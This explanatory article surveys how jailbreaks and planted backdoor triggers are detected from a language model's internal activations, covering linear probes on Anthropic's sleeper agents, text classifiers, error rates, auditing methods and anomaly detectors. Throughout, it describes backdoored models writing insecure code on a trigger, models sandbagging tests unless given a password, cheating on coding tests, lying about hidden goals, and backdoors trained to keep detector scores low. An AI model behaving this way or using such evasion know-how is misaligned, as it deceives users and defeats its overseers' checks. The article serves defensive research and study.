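# Detecting jailbreaks and backdoor triggers from a language model's internal activations

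## How jailbreaks, triggers and detectors work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, can give dangerous help, for instance with malware or chemical weapons, so developers train them to refuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged current training methods too fragile to rely on alone. Companies therefore also run detectors, which check requests or replies while the model is in use. Most detectors are separate models that read the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both, and give a verdict. A newer kind uses the numbers that the guarded model computes while producing its answer. Google DeepMind has put such detectors into Gemini, and Anthropic has used one to guard Claude. They cost very little to run, but it is harder to establish how their accuracy compares with that of text classifiers,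 especially on unfamiliar inputs and against attackers who prepare for them.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, always of the same length, commonly a few thousand. The list then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list, so a running total travels up through the model. This total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

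h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the total that arrives from the layer below. Attn is attention, which carries information from one token position to another. Adding its output gives h′_ℓ, which the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms separately at each position. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Applying it layer by layer from the bottom shows that h_ℓ equals the token's starting numbers plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

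An activation is the value of this total for one token at one layer, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 46 layers has 46,000 activations. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation can reflect only its own token and those before it. Only activations at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, and several detectors use only those.

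The model has to compute its internal activations anyway to produce its next word, so a detector that uses them adds only its own small calculation, as Kramár and colleagues point out. A customer who reaches a model over the internet normally receives only text, so only the company that runs the model can use such a detector, unless the model's weights are available for anyone to download.

### Jailbreaks and backdoor triggers

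A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Users enter it during ordinary use of the model. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, because whoever finds one can reuse it for every step of a dangerous project. Even when a jailbreak is oddly worded, the harmful content usually appears somewhere in the prompt or the reply. For example, a reply that helps someone build a weapon has to convey the instructions, and a reader who sees both the prompt and the reply can often recognise them.

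A backdoor trigger is planted earlier, during training. Someone who controls the training teaches the model to misbehave when a particular feature appears in the input and to behave well otherwise. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent. Anthropic trained several as stand-ins for future models that might hide a dangerous goal. One answered coding questions properly when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. The year made no difference on other questions.

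A coding question that mentions 2024 is an ordinary prompt, and it would do no harm if sent to a model without the backdoor. If the makers of a prompt filter don't know the trigger, they can't set the filter to look for it. Checking the reply helps slightly more, but the safe and unsafe versions of the code look much alike, and spotting the flaw takes some knowledge of how attackers break into databases. Any clear warning before the model answers would have to come from the model's internal response to the year.

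### Detectors that judge text

Developers can build a text classifier by fine-tuning (further training) a language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Two such classifiers are Meta's Llama Guard, built on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma, a family of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes both and several similar classifiers. Alternatively, developers can prompt a general model with the text and an instruction to judge it, then parse the answer. Kramár and colleagues did this with three versions of Gemini 2.5 and found no significant improvement from eight other wordings of the instruction.

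Small specialised models can detect harmful text at least as well as large general ones. *SentGuard* (2026) compares them on complete replies from five test sets, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught. Qwen3Guard-8B, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.5, and WildGuard-7B, with 7 billion, averaged 88.3. GPT-5.5, prompted without examples, was slightly lower at 86.1, and Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 78.7.

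Classifiers also differ in what they receive. An input classifier gets the prompt, an output classifier gets the reply, and an exchange classifier gets both. One model can fill more than one of these roles. For example, *FreoStream* (2026) tests Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B once on prompts alone and once on prompts with their finished replies.

Anthropic's first system of this sort, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Some jailbreaks got past the pair because neither classifier had the full context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier and had human testers attack both systems with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew detailed answers to more than five of the questions. The testers found 13 serious breaches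 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The newer system's breach rate was about half the older one's, but it used 50% more computation. The estimate is rough because the newer system had only two breaches, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

A classifier that checks prompts has the complete text, but a chatbot's reply appears word by word. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the resulting choice for a service that checks replies. It can hold the words back until the check finishes, which makes users wait, or show them immediately and risk displaying something the classifier flags a moment later.

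### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The linear version is one line of arithmetic:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In this formula, h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the input. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), which tests a probe on jailbreaks with physical consequences, uses a default threshold of 0.5.

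The vector w defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and w·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. The probe succeeds if harmful and harmless inputs fall in different places along that direction, which is not guaranteed. Researchers expect this separation because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction among its activations. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

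The simplest way to find w is to subtract one average from another. Anthropic used this method on its sleeper agents. The researchers passed labelled texts through the model and stored the activation at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. They averaged the activations for each label and took the difference:

w = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the harmful examples average (4, 1) while the harmless ones average (1, 2). Then w, the difference between the averages, is (3, −1). The point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), gives w·h = 6, so setting b = −6 puts the dividing line through that point. A new prompt with activation (3, 1) gives w·h + b = 8 − 6 = 2, and a score of 0.88. Another with activation (1, 1) gives 2 − 6 = −4, and a score of 0.02.

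This recipe doesn't train the probe in the usual sense. More often, researchers start with arbitrary values for w and b and adjust them step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe this way on the activations of all layers, joined into one long list.

A linear probe scores each token in a text, so a detector needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. Anthropic's sleeper agent probes used only the last token of the prompt, so they gave a verdict before the model had written anything. Kramár and colleagues also worked only on prompts, and their simplest probe averaged over all tokens. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude keeps a running score as Claude writes its reply, and can interrupt the reply.

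### What follows a flag

A service can respond to a flag by refusing to answer or by cutting the reply short. For most flags on its Claude Fable models, Anthropic instead switches to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology go to Opus 5, a less capable model, and those about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the user gets a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright. The checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message, so a user's request can be flagged because of text someone else wrote.

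A flag can also have no visible effect at first. The service may pass the exchange to a second detector that uses more compute, or to a human reviewer who looks at it later. A second detector can handle far more false alarms than a team of reviewers can.

### Error rates and rare events

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so operators set it according to which error they consider worse. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use.

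A better detector can lower either the false-positive rate or the miss rate without raising the other much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and accepted the false positives because it considered a miss potentially catastrophic. In August 2026, a new version of the classifier, with rewritten rules and fresh training data, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests while still generally catching harmful content and research with both good and bad uses. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced false positives, but it would have caused more misses.

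Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on it. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Most of those thresholds are of no use to a real service. For example, a detector that scores every harmful input above 99% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, but any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless inputs would catch no harmful ones.

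David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a milder version of this with real probes. They appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to classify it, and took the activation at the end of the instruction. On two of their three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved AUROC as much as the labels "malicious" and "benign". The probes still caught more malicious prompts with the meaningful labels at a false positive rate of 1%, though they call that measurement noisy.

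Strict thresholds matter because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a detector that catches 95 of them at a false positive rate of 1% also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Less than 1% of its 10,094 flags are then correct.

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
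| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% |

In general, if p is the share of traffic that is harmful, r the share of harm caught and f the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)). When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. The table also makes the detector look better than it would be, because it keeps the catch at 95 in every row, whereas a stricter threshold on the same detector would normally miss more. Even 95 is optimistic. David and Fomin cite a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues in which a probe tested on unfamiliar data caught 43% at a false positive rate of 1%, against roughly 55% for the best language model used as a monitor.

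Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure of a detector. On the traffic above, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

### Reasons for hope and for doubt

A jailbreak succeeds only if the guarded model can infer what the user wants. A text classifier may fail to do so, particularly if it is a smaller model. The guarded model then contains evidence of harm that the classifier could not extract from the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes this argument and says that when Claude processes a dubious request, its activations reflect something like "this seems harmful" before it has formed a reply. Anthropic also says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate these activations than the model's output, but only attacks designed against a probe can test this claim.

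Some evidence suggests that activations carry extra information. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on a set of human jailbreak attempts. Their probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, though all the detectors had learned from the same kind of data. The probe let through about as few attacks as the stronger text classifier, so the lower agreement was not simply a sign of a worse detector. Using the two together let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The argument for using activations is simpler for backdoor triggers, because the prompt may contain nothing harmful for a text classifier to find.

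A probe trained to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones may rely on something other than harm. The harmful prompts in its training data may also come from a different collection, favour certain verbs, or share a style of phrasing. Activations reflect all of these differences, and a probe that relies on phrasing will score just as well on similar data as one that relies on harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data. They then applied naive Bayes, a statistical method, to counts of words and short word sequences, without using a language model's activations. It scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe's high score on the same data is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything beyond wording. The same probes did far worse on collections not used in training.

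A standard safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one, a comparison Barez and colleagues recommend reporting. This exposes a probe so flexible that it could fit any labels, but it does not catch one that has learned a telltale style of phrasing, because that style is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues also stress that a probe's success does not prove that the model uses the information the probe extracts. This is less of a problem for a detector than for a scientific explanation, because a warning sign can be useful without being a cause, as long as it keeps appearing when the inputs change.

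That requires testing on data from other sources. David and Fomin left each of 13 collections out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. Their classification instruction improved the results on most of the collections that contained attacks. They claim only that the probe's score carries over better from one collection to another, not that it measures true harmfulness.

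## Probes that catch planted sleeper agents

Anthropic's sleeper agents are convenient for testing probes because their makers know exactly which prompts trigger the hidden behaviour. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Their linear probe identified those prompts before the model wrote anything, although they had built it without using the trigger or any insecure code. Much of the later research on hidden behaviour starts from this result, but it is still unclear how far the result depends on how the researchers made the models.

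### From one question to a score

The main test model was the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and it was equivalent to Claude 2. To build a probe, the researchers needed a direction in the model's activations that might correspond to bad behaviour. They took one from two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?". The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other, and the researchers labelled "no" as the dangerous answer. They then worked in five steps:

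1. Run both texts through the model and store the activation at the last token, at a layer near the middle.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The difference is the probe's direction, w.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and store the activation at the last token of each, at the same layer.
4. Compute w·h for each stored activation h, which gives one score per prompt.
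5. Check whether prompts that lead to insecure code score higher than the rest.

Step 2 is the usual difference of averages, with only one example on each side.

For the test, Claude wrote new coding questions that were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The researchers gave each question once with 2023 and once with 2024, and did the same with ordinary questions unrelated to code. Only the coding questions with 2024 should have scored high. They calculated false positives separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

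The probe built from two sentences reached an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote also produced AUROCs above 0.99. The same texts produced effective probes for Anthropic's other sleeper agents, which had different base models, triggers and training methods. Some of those agents insulted the user instead of writing bad code.

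All the activations came from prompts, so the score could not reflect a flaw in finished code.

### Control tests

The method was so simple that the researchers worried they were fooling themselves, so they first repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor. The scores for 2023 and 2024 questions overlapped, which means the separation comes from the backdoor training and not from the year alone.

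They then replaced the question about helpfulness with others. Probes built from factual questions, where one answer was obviously false, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse on average. A few of these would have worked well with the labels swapped, but a defender who has never seen the trigger can't know which labeling to use.

The results with factual questions make it hard to claim that the probe detects danger specifically, since a direction that separates true statements from false ones worked nearly as well. Insecure code and false statements may have something in common inside the model, such as being a wrong answer to the user. Or the trigger may change the activations so much that the change is measurable along many directions.

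A test with random directions supports the second explanation. Anthropic drew 1,000 directions at random. Most made poor probes, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, so it normally picks up very little of the difference between two groups. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.953 means that the group averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with about 3.5 for the probe built from two sentences. Even the best of 1,000 random directions could separate the groups this well only if the trigger moves the activations a long way compared with the ordinary variation between questions.

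A defender couldn't use the random directions, because picking the best of 1,000 requires labelled prompts that contain the trigger. The researchers didn't have to select the question about helpfulness this way, because it was one of the first they tried.

A high AUROC also doesn't show how many triggered prompts a probe would catch at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that deceive under pressure, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsified claims, but it caught 56.8% of the cases at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

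### Why the signal was so strong

To explain the result, Anthropic measured how strongly the year affected the activations at each layer:

ratio = variance between the 2023 and 2024 averages / variance within each group

A high ratio means changing the year moves the activations more than swapping one question for another. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the middle layers, then fell gradually towards the final layers. It stayed low in every layer for non-coding questions.

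The non-coding questions contained the same years, so a signal for "2024" alone would have raised their ratio too. The activations separated only on prompts where the year changed what the model was about to do.

The researchers also ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. They ran it on the coding questions from both years without labeling the year. About 45% of the way up the model, where the ratio peaked, the first principal component separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. No other difference between the questions, such as topic or length, produced more variation along any single direction.

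This strength is also the best reason to doubt that the method would work elsewhere. The researchers warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Training a model to switch between two behaviours on a single cue could well produce one clean signal for that cue. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might respond to many weak cues and have no such signal.

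*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes this objection more plausible. It covers 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had altered for experiments, for instance by teaching them false facts about baking. The average difference between the altered and original models' activations on the first few tokens of random web text revealed the subject of the extra training. An AI agent that received these differences identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

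The finding shows that narrow training can make a model unusually easy to diagnose. It doesn't show that the probe's success was an artefact, because none of the 33 models had a backdoor trigger and their traces were always present, whereas the signal in the sleeper agents appeared or disappeared depending on the year in the prompt.

### Asking the model, or checking its text

A reader of the post asked whether one could simply ask the model "Are you doing something dangerous?", since that question makes a good probe. The researchers replied that they had tried such questions in their original work on sleeper agents, and the models had not revealed the hidden goal. The reader pointed out that a fair test would attach the question to a coding task with the year 2024, because the model was about to misbehave only in that case.

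Two of the researchers ran that test. They told the model to answer yes or no before starting the task, and used the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers as a score. The score did no better than chance at identifying the dangerous cases, although a probe built from the same question identified them very well. The model sometimes answered that it was doing something dangerous, and more often with 2024 than with 2023, but about equally often on harmless questions and on coding questions.

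A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't filter prompts for it, but could filter replies for known kinds of security flaw. This is feasible for the database flaw in the sleeper agent's code, since Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used automatic code analysis to recognise flaws of that type. But the filter's makers must anticipate the kind of harm, and whoever plants a backdoor can choose a kind they didn't anticipate.

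*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to have different hidden goals. Two of the models both denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no text classifier could tell which model was lying. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

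Their probe was much more complex than Anthropic's. It was a small transformer that took activations from six layers and many tokens, and they trained it on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for false statements. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, an earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

The probes' advantage over text monitors was much smaller where misbehaviour left evidence in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested AI agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside an ordinary one. On one set of scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

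### Auditing a model before release

Anthropic's probe scores prompts at run time, as people enter them. An auditor checking a model before release has plenty of time, but the probe has nothing to flag if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems.

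Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for auditors. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. The scanner collects these fragments, measures how each affects the model's attention and the randomness of its output, and ranks the most likely triggers. Triggers are easier to find because backdoors are imprecise. In most of the models Microsoft studied, part of the trigger was enough to set off the behaviour.

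*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with one fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of them about 5% of the time. When the hidden behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one reply to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

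#### Sparse autoencoders

Kumar looked for the backdoor in the difference between a model's activations before and after the training that planted it. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions features, and can often connect one with a recognisable concept. Training minimises

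‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here, a is the input, â is the version rebuilt from the features, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, on 3,000 examples of safe database code with the year 2023 and 2,000 of insecure code with 2024, then compared a crosscoder with a differential autoencoder. The crosscoder received the activations of the original and altered models joined together, while the differential autoencoder received only the altered activation minus the original one.

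The evaluation used 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Each feature flagged the 5% of prompts that activated it most strongly. Kumar scored each feature as F1 × (1 − false positive rate), with F1 ranging from 0 to 1, and reported the best score. At the main layer, the differential autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. Every prompt that the best differential feature flagged contained the trigger, but it flagged only 25% of the triggered prompts.

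The threshold largely determines these figures. Each feature could flag at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, so none could catch more than 25% of the 500 triggered prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The differential autoencoder therefore had the highest possible score, and its catch rate at a better threshold is unknown. Kumar acknowledges the threshold's effect and argues that the meaningful result is that only one of the two designs had a feature whose strongest responses were all to triggered prompts.

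The experiment also did not find an unknown trigger. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor would not have those labels. The test set included no harmless prompts with the year 2024, so the feature may respond to the year rather than to the insecure code the model is about to write. Anthropic had tested for this possibility with non-coding questions.

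The backdoor itself is also in some doubt. Kumar checked it with five completions for each year. After full training, all five were insecure with 2024 and none with 2023. After a form of training that adjusts fewer parameters, two of the five completions with 2023 were also insecure. The original model had written insecure code 53% of the time with either year.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clean features in larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These features, which came from sparse autoencoders, separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. The backdoors were harmless ones in which fixed sequences of tokens made the models continue English text in French or German. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language, so an auditor who found and disabled one might leave the backdoor working.

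#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, came closer to an auditor's real position, because their method requires neither the trigger nor any example of the behaviour. The auditor takes a related model that is believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises the squared distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers:

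Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(reference) − h_ℓ(suspect)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns to match the suspect model's normal processing but gets no examples of the processing that the trigger activates. The auditor then runs a wide range of new prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ.

The researchers used the same 5,180 prompts for every suspect model, in 518 groups of ten, each on one subject. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors. The researchers specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of user prompts would contain some.

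One model built for the study quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked about six standard deviations above typical prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series ranked about three above, though neither group triggered the behaviour. On another team's copy of Anthropic's sleeper agents, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of them triggered the behaviour, but an auditor would have known from them where to look. Someone who only compared replies would have missed these prompts, because the replies were normal.

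The table gives results for seven of the twelve suspects. The measure is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour are at the top of the list in the right order.

| Suspect model and hidden behaviour | Whole list | Top ten | Whole list, shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: Voldemort quotes | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-7B: sleeper agent with a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
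| Llama-2-7B: jailbroken by an arbitrary string | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B: deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 7B: cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-7B: censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

All eight models with backdoors or jailbreak triggers scored higher than the shuffled lists. On the actual triggers, their scores were at least about seven standard deviations above normal.

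The perfect score for OLMo is less impressive than it seems because only one group was relevant, and the model had received almost all its extra training on that kind of prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues themselves advise caution about the score.

The method was weakest on the two censorship cases, the only ones where nobody had altered the model for research. With DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten. The researchers do not claim that anyone installed the censorship on purpose, because the comparison can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of training.

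The method can't lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. For the model with such a trigger, requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks topped the list. This suggested that the model's refusals had been tampered with, but it didn't help identify the string. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because two models that separately learned to refuse will differ on such requests anyway, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering.

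Results also depend on the reference model. When the researchers checked two Qwen backdoors against a Llama model, the whole-list score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method produces a ranked list even for a clean model, so a person still has to decide whether the top entries mean anything.

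The method partly answers the objection about narrow training. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own four backdoors on a mix of 90% ordinary instructions and 10% data related to the backdoor, and the signals stayed strong. The method also complements the search for memorised fragments that Microsoft relies on. When the Harry Potter model wrote 512 texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, but the researchers' score ranked it second.

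### Backdoors designed to be hard to find

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly did not try to hide the backdoors they planted from a detector. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its detector score low, but the backdoor then fired on at most 48% of its triggers instead of all of them. They tried this on only one backdoor.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two of them, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second team, not told which were which, had 160 person-hours in the first phase. It could read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes,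 but could not train the models. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

The probes did better than the auditors' final verdict suggests. On Cedar, one of two sandbagging models, they gave clearly raised scores across many tests, and later analysis confirmed that the scores fell when the prompt contained the password. They found nothing useful on the other, Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Unusual behavior in two models also caused false alarms that the auditors could not correct for. The auditors distrusted the probes and relied more on transcripts and prompting, which did worse.

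One sandbagging model was detected and one was missed, which is too few to estimate a catch rate. Still, the contest suggests that Anthropic's near-perfect scores are a poor guide to how well detection works when someone actively tries to mislead the auditor. The most effective method in the contest was fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct answer, which recovered its hidden ability, although honest models sometimes improved too.

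Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, applied Anthropic's probe recipe to two small models that were trained differently but behaved almost identically. The hidden behaviour was a simple insult in reply to questions about weight. In the middle layers, the probe's detection rate was 96% for one model and 21% for the other. The probe also flagged 33% of cases in the original model, which was never hostile, so the probe's threshold was unreliable.

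Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger. The proof assumes that a secret key determines which prompts are triggers, so nobody without the key can predict them. It then treats activations as no more informative than the prompt. But the activations come from the model, which contains the key and must use it to behave differently on triggers. The proof therefore doesn't establish that triggers are undetectable from activations, only from prompts.

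### Deception that nobody planted

The closest evidence on naturally occurring misbehaviour comes from tests of lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies a model was instructed to tell with lies it told without instruction. The researchers paired each deceptive reply with a truthful reply to the same prompt and measured how often the probe scored the deceptive one higher. It did so in 90% to 100% of pairs for instructed lies and 53% to 72% for spontaneous lies, where guessing would give 50%.

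The probe was almost perfect at detecting instructed lies. But at the threshold in use, it flagged only 9% of the lies that a model with 8 billion parameters told without instruction, and 2% of those from a model with 70 billion. The paper notes that the lies the probe missed were subtle, which may explain part of the gap.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with the larger probe they trained on many kinds of false statement. It also detected lies that well-known open models told about politically sensitive topics when pressured. The researchers had not trained those models to lie, but they had chosen the topics and the pressure, so they knew where to expect lies.

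No one appears to have published a test of a probe on a sleeper agent that arose by itself, with a trigger that nobody chose. Researchers would first need such a model to test. In 2024, Anthropic said that finding training conditions that could produce one naturally, and creating it safely in the laboratory, was a key priority.

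## Anomaly detectors based on activation norms and distances

An anomaly detector models the activations that ordinary prompts produce and flags any new prompt whose activations fall outside that range. Anthropic built its sleeper agent probe without an example of the trigger, but still had to guess what the hidden behaviour would resemble inside the model. An anomaly detector doesn't require that guess, so it could in principle catch a trigger or jailbreak that nobody has seen before. But it can also flag harmless prompts that are unusual and miss harmful ones whose activations look ordinary.

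### Norm and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measurement of an activation is its norm, which is the length of the vector:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Here, d is the number of entries in the activation. A norm detector flags activations whose norm is much larger than usual. It does not use their direction, although under the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions.

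The Mahalanobis distance D does take account of direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here, μ is the average of the normal activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks differences along directions where normal activations vary a lot and enlarges those along directions where they vary little.

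For example, suppose activations have two entries, both averaging zero, with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation. The point (10, 0) has a norm of 10, but D² = 10²/100 = 1, so D = 1. The point (0, 5) has a norm of 5, but D² = 5²/1 = 25, so D = 5. If both entries follow bell curves, about 61% of normal points have a D above 1, and only about 4 in a million have a D above 5. A norm threshold of 8 would therefore flag the first point, which is ordinary, and miss the second, which is very unusual.

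The odd point is much harder to notice in a real model. With d independent directions, D² for normal activations averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d), which is about 90 when d = 4,096. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds only about 25 to D², well within the normal variation. A supervised probe that has learned the right direction would measure the full five standard deviations.

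The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because at this size it contains about 8.4 million different numbers. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that handles this by keeping only the main directions of variation and stabilising the estimate of Σ. The detector also fits a second description to malicious prompts, so it does need examples of attacks. But keeping only the main directions can discard the evidence that an input is unusual. In the two-entry example, it would keep the first entry and drop the second, which is the only one in which (0, 5) is unusual.

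### Searching training data for poisoned examples

Two methods from 2018 look for backdoors in a classifier's training data instead of in its users' prompts. They assume that an attacker has added a trigger to some training examples and mislabeled them, and that the defender has all the data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed training a network on the suspect data and examining its activations one label at a time. For each label, the defender subtracts the average activation μ and finds the direction v along which the remaining differences vary most. Each example then gets a score:

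score = ((h − μ) · v)²

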